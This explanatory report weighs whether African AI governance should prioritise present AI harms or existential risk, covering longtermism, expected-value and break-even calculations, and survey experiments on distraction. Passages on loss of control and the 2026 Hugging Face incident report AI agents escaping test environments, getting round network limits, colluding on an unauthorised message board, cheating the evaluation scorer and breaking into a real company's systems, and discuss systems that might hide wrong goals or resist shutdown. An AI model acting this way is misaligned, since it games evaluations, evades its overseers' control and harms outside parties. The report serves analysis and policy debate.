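# Immediate harms or existential risk: what African AI governance should put first

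## The two agendas and the choices African governments face

AI governance means the laws, public bodies, budgets and international agreements that governments use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. African governments have little money and few specialists for this work, and their advisers disagree about how to use them. Some want governments to deal with the damage AI systems already do, or to keep the money for electricity, clinics and schools. Others believe the most advanced systems could kill enormous numbers of people, including Africans, and that African states should help prevent this. Still others think the same measures can both reduce existing harms and help prevent a catastrophe.

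### What the terms cover

Immediate harms are damage from AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions, disinformation, surveillance, exploited data workers and wrong medical advice. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in Uganda, where police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists objected because the government had a poor record on human rights. Even if the cameras work as their makers intended, they can cause harm, depending on whom the police look for and whether a court will hear a complaint.

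Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war or famine that ruined one country would not count. People who worry about existential risk from AI mostly focus on two ways it could happen.

One is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain, defines this as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions must hold together. The system must be able to plan over long periods, hide its actions from the people monitoring it, and keep running when they try to stop it. It must tend to use those abilities against people's wishes. And someone must have given it a way to act, such as internet access or permission to run code and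 move money.

The middle condition can arise because developers shape a model's goals through training rather than writing them line by line, and training can produce the wrong goals. This surprises people new to the subject, who expect a machine to do what its makers told it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The error is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with a similarly wrong goal might hide it or resist shutdown to keep an overseer from correcting it.

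The other route is misuse, in which a person or group uses a powerful model to make a biological weapon or attack the computer systems that run a country's power and banks. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. An engineered pathogen would spread beyond the country where someone released it, which is probably the clearest reason for an African government to care about misuse.

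Nobody can say with confidence how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Many AI risks are more serious than a misused camera but far less serious than human extinction. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) defines severe AI risk as a material risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that thousands of people will die or suffer grave injury, or that a country will lose the equivalent of 5% of its GDP. Either would be a national disaster, though thousands of deaths are still about a million times fewer than extinction would cause.

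Definitions of "catastrophic" vary widely. Ireri and colleagues note that California legislators apply the word to a risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things such as democratic norms. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% probability of reaching that threshold by late 2030. This result is alarming, but it is not an estimate of extinction risk, because a wave of fraud could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone.

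### A continent of users

African states face both kinds of danger mostly as buyers and users of AI. Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, a figure cited in Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026). The United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, and two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). A government in Accra or Lusaka can regulate how its own ministries, banks and police use a model, but it has almost no say in how a company in California trains one.

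AI use is also low. Bengio and colleagues estimate that probably under 10% of people across much of Africa have adopted it. Low adoption limits some immediate harms but offers no protection against extinction. Even immediate harms can reach people who don't use AI themselves, since a Ugandan who has never used a chatbot can still end up in a facial recognition database.

African governments also differ greatly from one another. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, stresses how widely the continent's fifty-four countries vary in institutions, digital infrastructure and experience of regulation. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, counted thirteen states with an AI strategy, fourteen drafting one, and another twenty-three with either no strategy or no data.

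The African Union (AU), the continent's intergovernmental body, is supposed to make up for some of this. In July 2024 its members approved a Continental AI Strategy, a framework for adopting and governing AI. Segun and colleagues see its main use as coordinating African positions so that they carry more weight abroad. But enforcement is left to national governments, and the AU does not always take part in international talks. Tombe and Kilungu point out that it was absent from the 2024 talks on autonomous weapons, in which seventeen African states took part.

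### What a government can prioritise

For a government, prioritising one danger can mean at least four things: spending money on it, assigning skilled staff to it, giving it legislative time, or raising it in international forums.

Competition is fiercest over the budget. Only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had access to electricity in 2022, according to Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries*, and governments have to justify spending on any new AI office against that need. Skilled staff may be even scarcer than money. Few officials anywhere can test a frontier model or audit a credit-scoring system, and Orembo thinks it unlikely that every African country could build its own institution to do this. Legislative time is also limited, and a parliament that spends a session on deepfakes has less time for data protection.

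Voice abroad means seats, speeches and votes at the United Nations or in the international network of AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced AI), where Iluobe and Selvan count a single African member. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, recommend engaging with international bodies because they expect it to cost little and bring large benefits.

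A government can set different priorities for its spending, laws and diplomacy. Its finance ministry could put the whole AI budget into health while parliament took up election disinformation and the country's ambassador argued for a treaty on frontier AI. Such a split makes some sense because, as Iluobe and Selvan observe, governments can do a good deal about disinformation or biased systems with domestic regulation, but no single country can deal with a loss of human oversight over advanced AI. On that view, governments should put immediate harms first in spending and legislation, and existential risk first in diplomacy.

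The two agendas are hardest to separate in staffing. A diplomat in a technical negotiation needs advice from someone who understands the models, and in a small ministry that person is likely to be the one who should be auditing the credit-scoring system.

### Three claims about crowding out

Crowding out happens when one concern takes attention, money or staff that another would otherwise have received. People in the African debate make three claims about crowding out and often treat them as one.

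*The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026), an essay in the online magazine Africa Is a Country, presents AI researchers' warnings of existential risk as a distraction from the real damage. Seymour connects the warnings with "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. The warnings can crowd out work on present harms only where the two concerns compete for the same money or attention, as they do for a newspaper's front page or a foundation's AI grants. An African ministry that spends nothing on existential risk has no such spending to redirect to present harms. If the warnings do harm in Africa, they probably do it through foreign funders, foreign media and the agendas of international meetings.

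A different complaint is that existential risk takes money away from poverty, health and education, whether that money comes from aid, philanthropy or the national budget as a whole. The dispute involves longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The complaint easily widens into an objection to all AI policy. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said in 2025 that Africa should not even be talking about AI while people lack electricity. Taken literally, this would also rule out work on biased algorithms and election deepfakes.

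The remaining claim is that enthusiasm for AI crowds out safety work of both kinds, because governments want to adopt it fast for economic growth. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed this mood in 2026: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI." Iluobe and Selvan find one defence of it incomplete, that safety is a luxury good that poor states sensibly put off until they have met basic needs. They answer that disinformation and misuse of surveillance have already arrived, and that large technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent. Wiaterek and colleagues also see safety lagging far behind the drive to use AI for economic growth.

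Any of the three claims could be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest. Suppose a government has a polished plan for an AI hub but no one to test the systems it buys. That would support the charge against enthusiasm, but it would not show whether extinction warnings caused the displacement. If those warnings stopped, the government would still have no one to test the systems.

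### Why the question sharpened in 2026

For years, existential risk hardly figured in African debates about AI. In Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future*, Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke identify eight frames for discussing AI on the continent. These include leapfrogging, protection from harm, resistance to extraction and sovereignty, but not extinction.

Events in 2026 made loss of control harder to leave out. In February Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems could not operate on their own for long enough to escape control. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, announced about a week apart that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.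 Both companies could still pause evaluations and add monitoring, so this was not loss of control in the sense above, but the models' behaviour outside the laboratory included some of what people fear. In July the United Nations (2026) released the first report of its scientific panel on AI, whose members warned that safeguards could not keep pace with what the systems can do.

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence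 aligned with human intentions.

Coxon's argument was not new, but it reached a much larger audience than before. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports over 100 million views for Coxon within days, against 6.1 million for a nearly identical resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024. He attributes much of the difference to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres by the time Coxon resigned, and adds that a belief can spread simply because people keep encountering it. The size of the audience is therefore poor evidence that Coxon is right. The politicians whose reactions Lichtenberg lists are all American or British, but African readers soon encountered the question too. Seymour's essay came out ten days after the resignation, and on 24 September the technology outlet TechCabal published *Could AI threaten humanity?*, for which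 Adoyi (2026) had asked eight Africans whether AI might eventually kill us all.

### Who holds what

Seymour thinks that extinction warnings distract from the damage AI is doing now. Elumelu puts electricity before any discussion of AI. Abiy and most of the other African leaders whose statements Iluobe and Selvan collected put adoption and growth first. Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, accepts that the dangers of frontier models are a legitimate concern but wants African institutions to test how AI fails where Africans encounter it. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo treat catastrophe, including extinction, as an African concern that calls for African experts. Segun and colleagues want a single African safety agenda that covers both "immediate" and "remote" risks. Iluobe and Selvan also see the two as complementary, and want governments to pay much more attention to long-term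 risks.

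## The longtermism dispute: future lives against present poverty

In December 2022 the South African news site Daily Maverick published an attack on longtermism by Wim Naudé, an economist at RWTH Aachen University in Germany and a visiting professor at the University of Johannesburg. In *Longtermism*, Naudé objects to how longtermists weigh future lives against present ones. This is a more basic objection than Seymour's later complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. If the people who may one day exist vastly outnumber the living, then on longtermist reasoning a tiny improvement in their prospects can outweigh any amount of present poverty. Naudé thinks African countries would suffer if people acted on that reasoning.

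He worries that longtermist reasoning could lead people to accept the loss of a billion lives now to benefit a trillion beings in the far future. He says even longtermists who reject that conclusion would want to move money out of development aid. He gives no figure for aid lost this way, so his article is more a warning than evidence of harm.

He also distrusts the people who hold the view. He names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had given millions to promote longtermism and was by then under arrest. He suspects that such people really want AI to make them immortal. He wants to stop longtermists from capturing policy at the United Nations and the African Union, and he advises African governments to stay out of the excitement over AI.

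Naudé cares about future generations, and he believes the way to look after them is to solve the problems of people alive today. He points out that development economists have long been concerned with equality between generations.

### The quotations and their originals

Much of Naudé's case rests on what longtermists have written. His best-known quotation is genuine and comes from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill. They wrote that in evaluating actions we can often, at first, "ignore all the effects contained in the first 100 (or even 1000) years". Naudé leaves out the next sentence, where they write, if anything more bluntly, that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

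The context makes Greaves and MacAskill's position a little easier to defend. Their main example is a philanthropist with $10,000 who will consider any project. A footnote extends the example to public money, but only for officials whose remit is simply to do the most good, rather than to run a health or transport system. An African health minister has no such remit. But Greaves and MacAskill also argue that their view probably covers a fairly wide range of other decisions.

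As Naudé mentions, Greaves and MacAskill later deleted the sentence, dropping it from their definition of the view in their 2021 revision. They now say that, where their thesis holds, a decision-maker can identify the best or nearly the best choices by looking at first only at what happens in the far future (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). This is much the same idea in milder words, and the paper's conclusion did not change. They also added that present benefits are not small in any absolute sense. *New Global Priorities Institute working papers* (Global Priorities Institute, 2021) lists the new definition among the main changes, along with new sections on tiny probabilities and on our ignorance of the far future.

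The 2021 argument also relies only on far-future projects that do no net harm in the near future, a change that bears directly on Naudé's fears. This condition answers the charge about a billion deaths, since a plan to sacrifice a billion living people would not qualify. It doesn't answer the complaint about aid, because Greaves and MacAskill measure benefit and harm against a baseline in which the money is wasted. Moving a budget from malaria nets to AI research therefore doesn't count as harm, even if children die because they lack nets.

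Naudé also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who valued a cut in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion human lives. The quotation comes from a 2013 article, but Naudé omits the first half of the sentence. There, Bostrom gives the estimate of the future behind this figure, which includes minds running as software, only a 1% chance of being correct. This caveat makes the claim more careful, but probably wouldn't make it more persuasive to a finance minister.

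Naudé is less fair to an earlier Bostrom paper on the lives lost for every century that humanity delays settling other galaxies. He reads it as a reason to settle space sooner. Greaves and MacAskill correctly describe it as an argument for making such settlement more likely to happen at all, so someone who accepted it would give preventing extinction a much higher priority than building rockets.

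Nick Beckstead, a longtermist whom Naudé does not name, made the remark most likely to offend African readers. He wrote in his 2013 doctoral thesis that it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that people in richer countries innovate and produce more, so saving them has larger ripple effects. He also said that the two lives matter about equally by ordinary humanitarian standards.

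Other things are rarely equal, since saving a life costs far less in a poor country. But that does not justify the ranking, because anyone who values a life partly for its effects on the distant future will tend to favour people who already have more. This is the best evidence in Naudé's article that the principle itself, apart from its billionaire backers, could work against Africans.

### How a small risk becomes a vast number

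Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as saving 100 people for certain. Greaves and MacAskill use expected value to compare AI safety work with the best ways of helping people now.

They start by estimating how many future lives there could be. Ten billion people per century for 10,000 centuries, a plausible span for a mammal species, makes 100 trillion lives (10^14). This is their most cautious estimate. Their main estimate is 10^24, because even a very small chance that humans or digital beings spread across the galaxy greatly raises the average.

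They then estimate how much spending could reduce the risk. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, well below the 1–10% they report as typical of expert judgment. They suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. That would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.

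If $1 billion spent on AI safety buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of preserving 100 trillion lives, it saves a billion lives in expectation, or 100 lives per $100. Insecticide-treated bednets, their benchmark for what money can reliably do in the near future, save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. AI safety spending therefore does 4,000 times as much good as bednets, even on their smallest estimate of future lives. On their main estimate, $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

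This argument works only if a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Suppose a government valued well-being 1% less for each year it lay in the future, and the population stayed constant. The first century would outweigh all later ones combined, however long humanity lasted. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount like this would defeat their argument. They reject discounting because they see no reason for a life to matter less because it comes later. Nearly all moral philosophers agree with them, but in a survey Greaves and MacAskill cite, only 38% of economists who specialise in discounting did.

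The effects of the spending also have to last. Most effects of what people do today will fade within a few centuries, and if all of them did, the size of the future would hardly matter. Extinction is permanent because humanity would not evolve a second time. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a takeover by AI, or by a dictator using AI, could also last indefinitely, since a system that can copy itself need never die or hand over power.

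### Where the argument is weak

Naudé repeats the charge of "Pascalian fanaticism", named after Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies a bet at almost any odds. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the 2021 paper, it can seem fanatical to spend $1 billion on a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the same sum would almost certainly help a great many people now. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most pressing objections to their view.

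They reply, in part, that refusing such bets also has consequences that are hard to accept. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that any theory for valuing uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may recommend risking arbitrarily great gains, at arbitrarily long odds, for an enormous prize. It may allow people to pass up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. This is a difficulty for critics of longtermism, but it doesn't prove the longtermists right, because risking everything at long odds is also one of the unattractive features.

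One chance in 100,000 is not too small for a state to act on. The assumed length of the future seems a weaker part of the argument. The figure of 100 trillion lives assumes that humanity, if it survives AI, will last about a million more years. If instead every later century brought a 5% chance of extinction from some other cause, humanity could expect roughly twenty more centuries and 200 billion more lives, and each $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.2 lives. That is still eight times better than bednets, but an eightfold advantage based on guesses is a poor reason to take money from a health budget.

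Another objection is that we have no idea how our actions will affect the far future. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would have missed the value of science and might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently. They reply that expected value calculations already account for this uncertainty. We can think that research meant to make AI safer will help more often than it backfires without knowing what the year 3000 will be like.

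That seems right, but it leaves the size of the help unknown. Greaves and MacAskill themselves show how bednets could save more lives per dollar. If there are 100 trillion future lives and a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion cuts that chance by 0.001% of its original value, AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, far fewer than bednets. They call this combination of numbers unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious. They also say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is. The bednet figure is based on measured results, while the 1% of catastrophes that $1 billion would prevent is their own estimate.

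The estimate also dates from a time when few people worked on the problem. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect "crucial" to their argument, and reported that the one major foundation focused on advanced AI was spending under $30 million a year on it. As donors give more and fund the best projects, each further dollar should do less.

Someone can accept the argument without applying it to every budget. *The scope of longtermism*, another of the papers on the institute's 2021 list, argues that far-future effects often don't dominate when a decision-maker must work within a specific cause area. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal view that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive one, in which the far future decides nearly every choice. Someone running a malaria programme could accept the minimal view and still buy bed nets. Greaves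 and Tarsney leave open which view is more plausible.

None of these points answers Naudé's complaint that rich people are setting priorities for poor people. He argues from a 1995 growth model by the economists Andrea Baranzini and François Bourguignon that existential risk is a concern of rich countries and technology elites. He also quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls the excitement over AI "a rich-world preoccupation".

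The complaint has force as an argument about power, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A model that predicts who will worry about extinction can't predict who would die in it, and a belief does not become false because billionaires hold it. The concern about power is that if a foundation moves $100 million from clinics to AI research, the people who relied on the clinics suffer a definite loss without being asked. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't settle the matter, because Greaves and MacAskill find that their conclusion still holds with that adjustment, and the people who lose the clinics still haven't consented.

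The two sides are closer than they sound on whether helping people now also helps future generations. Naudé believes that solving present problems is the way to care for those generations. Greaves and MacAskill say that handing out bednets could also be the best thing anyone can do for the far future, but they think this unlikely because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same project were best for both the present and the far future. Neither side has measured the far-future effects of bednets.

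### Reasons that need no longtermism

Extinction would also kill every African now alive, roughly 1.5 billion people. An official who gives no weight to people living in the year 3000 still has a reason to care about a danger that might arrive within ten years, as long as the danger is real and someone can reduce it.

In a 2024 paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues go further and argue that poorer countries have their own reasons to care. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that match or beat people at economically valuable tasks, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They discuss six dangers and, for most of them, identify a weakness in poorer countries that would make the damage worse.

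The economic danger is that AI could replace the cheap labour that many of these countries have relied on, or hope to rely on, for growth. They sell this labour through factories or online work such as IT services and telemarketing. If software can do that work, foreign companies may move it back to their own countries and automate it. The countries that build the AI would keep most of the gains, while the others would lose export income they need for health and education.

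The main danger of AI weapons in armed conflict is who might obtain them. Africa had more than fifty conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Some analysts expect such groups to lack the knowledge and computing power for advanced AI weapons, but Abungu and colleagues answer that foreign powers could supply the weapons, as several have reportedly supplied drones and arms to the two sides in Sudan. Fighters could also adapt commercial products or buy weapons from smugglers.

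Abungu and colleagues' account of dictatorship has the clearest mechanism. A ruler who orders a massacre needs soldiers willing to carry it out, and soldiers sometimes refuse or turn on the ruler. An AI system under the ruler's control might do neither. They note that by 1980 about 25 of 45 African countries had experienced one-party or military rule, and they doubt that weak courts and underfunded civil society groups could resist a government with such a system.

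They also fear that persuasive AI will manipulate people who trust technology, and that systems trained mostly on Western data will further marginalize other cultures. The argument about manipulation is weaker because it relies on surveys showing high trust in AI in a few large developing countries, and on a link between less schooling and belief in scientific misinformation. Neither shows how well an African voter would resist a persuasive chatbot.

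The last risk Abungu and colleagues discuss is extinction, caused by AI systems that learn the wrong goals and resist correction. They say that mass death in the Global South would be particularly unjust if the technology behind it came from richer countries and mostly benefited them, and that losing all future generations would go against the care for descendants found in the traditions of many ethnic communities. Their point about descendants is a useful corrective to Naudé, who treats concern for the distant future as the creed of a rich elite, although caring about one's descendants is very different from the longtermist practice of multiplying probabilities by 10^24.

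The paper mostly argues for preparing for powerful AI, and only a small part of it is about extinction. A government could accept five of its six concerns and still doubt that AI will ever escape human control. The extinction section is also the least specific to poorer countries, since a misaligned system could kill everyone whether or not a country had weak courts or poor schools.

Other African supporters of AI safety work have noticed that extinction is a hard subject to raise with officials. One organiser in Nigeria, who belongs to the effective altruism movement (people who look for the ways to do the most good), says that government officials there see existential risk as abstract, Western and somebody else's problem, but respond at once to a warning that Nigeria could become an economic colony again, with foreign companies taking its data and replacing its workers.

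This is one person's experience, and it may reflect who attended. The organiser also runs courses on AI safety for researchers and policymakers, and says that participants ask why nobody had told them about the subject before. Officials with little time and a budget to defend may prefer to discuss a danger that a ministry is already responsible for. Another African effective altruist, in an introduction to AI risk, similarly judged that job losses and other disruption were more likely to reach Africa soon than a rogue AI system.

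Talking about sovereignty may persuade governments to listen, but it could also change what they then do. An official who fears dependence on foreign technology might subsidise a national AI company, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The organiser thinks the two aims support each other, because a policymaker who understands how oversight of AI can fail will be more useful both at home and in international negotiations.

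### An illustrative break-even calculation

A rough calculation with illustrative round numbers shows what an African government would have to believe before it spent health money on preventing extinction. Suppose Africa has 1.5 billion people and proven health programmes save a life for $5,000, a little more than the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill took from the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2020. A government with $5 million could then save 1,000 lives through these programmes.

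Now suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction within ten years. Expected African deaths are 1% of 1.5 billion, or 15 million. To match the health programme, a $5 million safety programme would have to prevent 1,000 expected deaths by cutting the risk by one part in 15,000. The required cut would be very different if the assumed probability were different.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Expected African deaths | Cut in the risk needed, at $5,000 per life | Cut in the risk needed, at $4,000 per life |
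|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 150,000 | 1 part in 150 | 1 part in 120 |
| 1% | 15 million | 1 part in 15,000 | 1 part in 12,000 |
| 10% | 150 million | 1 part in 150,000 | 1 part in 120,000 |

The result depends heavily on the probability and only slightly on the cost of saving a life. People who have studied the question disagree about the probability by more than the table's whole range. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade belongs in the bottom row, and Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious 0.1% per century, spread evenly over the century, belongs in the top row.

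A government also needs to estimate how much $5 million would reduce the risk. If $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, then $5 million should prevent about one in 20,000. At a 1% risk of extinction, that would save 750 African lives in expectation, slightly fewer than the health programme. At 10% it would save 7,500, far more than the health programme. At 0.01% it would save seven or eight, so on Greaves and MacAskill's own cautious figures, and counting only Africans now alive, the health programme would save more than a hundred times as many lives.

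An African government might do much better or much worse than that average. Abungu and colleagues think that purely domestic measures would have limited effect, because people can get around a national block on an online model and the data centres may be abroad. They recommend expert study groups on highly capable AI, national and regional policies that address it, and coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments. These are cheap, but nobody knows how far they would lower the risk. The doubt is plain in the title that Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) gave to an earlier article on the subject, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*

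At $5,000 per life, the programme has to lower the probability of extinction by the same absolute amount in every row, one in 1.5 million. Suppose an international agreement would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. A $5 million diplomatic effort would then break even if it had one chance in 1,500 of making the difference between agreement and failure, which may be plausible for a state that leads a large bloc of votes. But if the initial risk is only 0.01%, no agreement could lower it by a tenth of a percentage point.

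The result also depends on what the safety programme is compared with. Health programmes that save a life for $5,000 are among the best available, and a government that cancels a safety programme may well spend the money on something else. If the alternative were a technology park that saved nobody, the safety programme would need to do far less good to be the better use of the money.

The sum also gives informed guesswork the same weight as counts of deaths in places that received bednets. It leaves out the possibility that a badly designed safety programme would do harm. But it also leaves out two benefits of safety work, which could prevent disasters short of extinction and train people who could also check the AI systems that hospitals and police forces already use.

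The calculation also leaves out deaths outside Africa. Counting everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people, increases the safety programme's expected lives saved more than fivefold. At a 1% risk, the figure rises from 750 to about 4,100, which is more than the health programme saves. A government that answers to its own citizens may reasonably decline to count foreigners equally, but then it should not bear the cost alone, and richer countries that would also benefit have a reason to pay for African safety work.

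Counting future generations would change the result far more. If the 100 trillion future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate count in full, the safety programme would need to lower the probability of extinction by only one in 100 billion to break even.

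## Tests of whether extinction warnings displace attention and money

Naudé expected longtermists to draw money away from development aid. Seymour thinks extinction warnings from AI researchers already draw attention away from the damage AI is doing. Researchers have checked these claims against surveys, laws and grant records, but mainly in the United States and Britain, and an African government can use only some of the results.

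### Seymour's argument and the Hugging Face break-in

Seymour thinks Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and that their belief is useful to the industry they are warning about.

Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. When researchers say that a model wants something, they are describing a regular pattern in its output, which may help them predict it. The extinction story requires a wrong goal that actually drives what the system does. In his account, criti-hype, a term he borrows from Vinsel, slides from the harmless sense of "goal" to the alarming one. The danger then becomes a reason to keep building, on the grounds that if someone is going to build such a machine, it should be conscientious people. Seymour adds that apocalyptic talk has not hurt AI companies' valuations, and mentions internal reports of a $965 billion valuation for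 Anthropic.

The point about goals matters less than he suggests, because a device can do harm without wanting anything, as when a badly wired thermostat burns down a house. The valuation is also weak evidence, since investors may be paying for a product that sells well despite the warnings.

Seymour's main example is a July 2026 break-in. OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during ExploitGym, an exercise that measured their hacking ability. For the exercise, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests and connected them to software that let them act as autonomous coders. On Seymour's account, the models inferred that a Hugging Face server held the solutions to their tasks, got round the limits on their network access and broke in. He concludes that "nothing went rogue" and that the episode reveals, if anything, how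 sloppy OpenAI was in its competition with Anthropic.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report for the testing organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a hack that lasted several days and was coordinated by the agents on an unauthorised message board. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, much of the traffic was about passing supposedly impossible tasks by tricking the program that scored the answers. The attack grew out of that effort, and the agents seem to have carried it out mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers.

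This makes it hard to argue that the models simply did as instructed. OpenAI had told them to solve hacking exercises, but not to organise among themselves, cheat the scorer or attack another company's real systems. Seymour is right that OpenAI was careless. The investigators took no pay, but they depended on the company for access and for about $400,000 in credits to run its models. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters the company still had not disclosed.

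But neither reading of the break-in shows whether extinction warnings distract anyone. A warning can draw attention from other dangers, or be ignored, whether or not the danger it describes is real.

### What headlines did to people's concern

The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

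Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

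Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group did.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
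| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
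| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck.

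The extinction headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people more worried about what AI could do now, the opposite of distraction, but that effect faded in the third study.

One result favours Seymour. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the adjusted P value narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third study had more participants, and each rated every statement rather than one picked at random. It found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. The third study is therefore compatible with a small distraction effect, but not with one as big as the second study suggested.

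The article's title is therefore stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi repeat its claim in their introduction and discussion, but when summarizing their measurements they write more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further. It calls the findings "rather definitive" and presents them as showing that extinction warnings clearly increase concern about immediate risks, although that increase was significant in only one of the studies.

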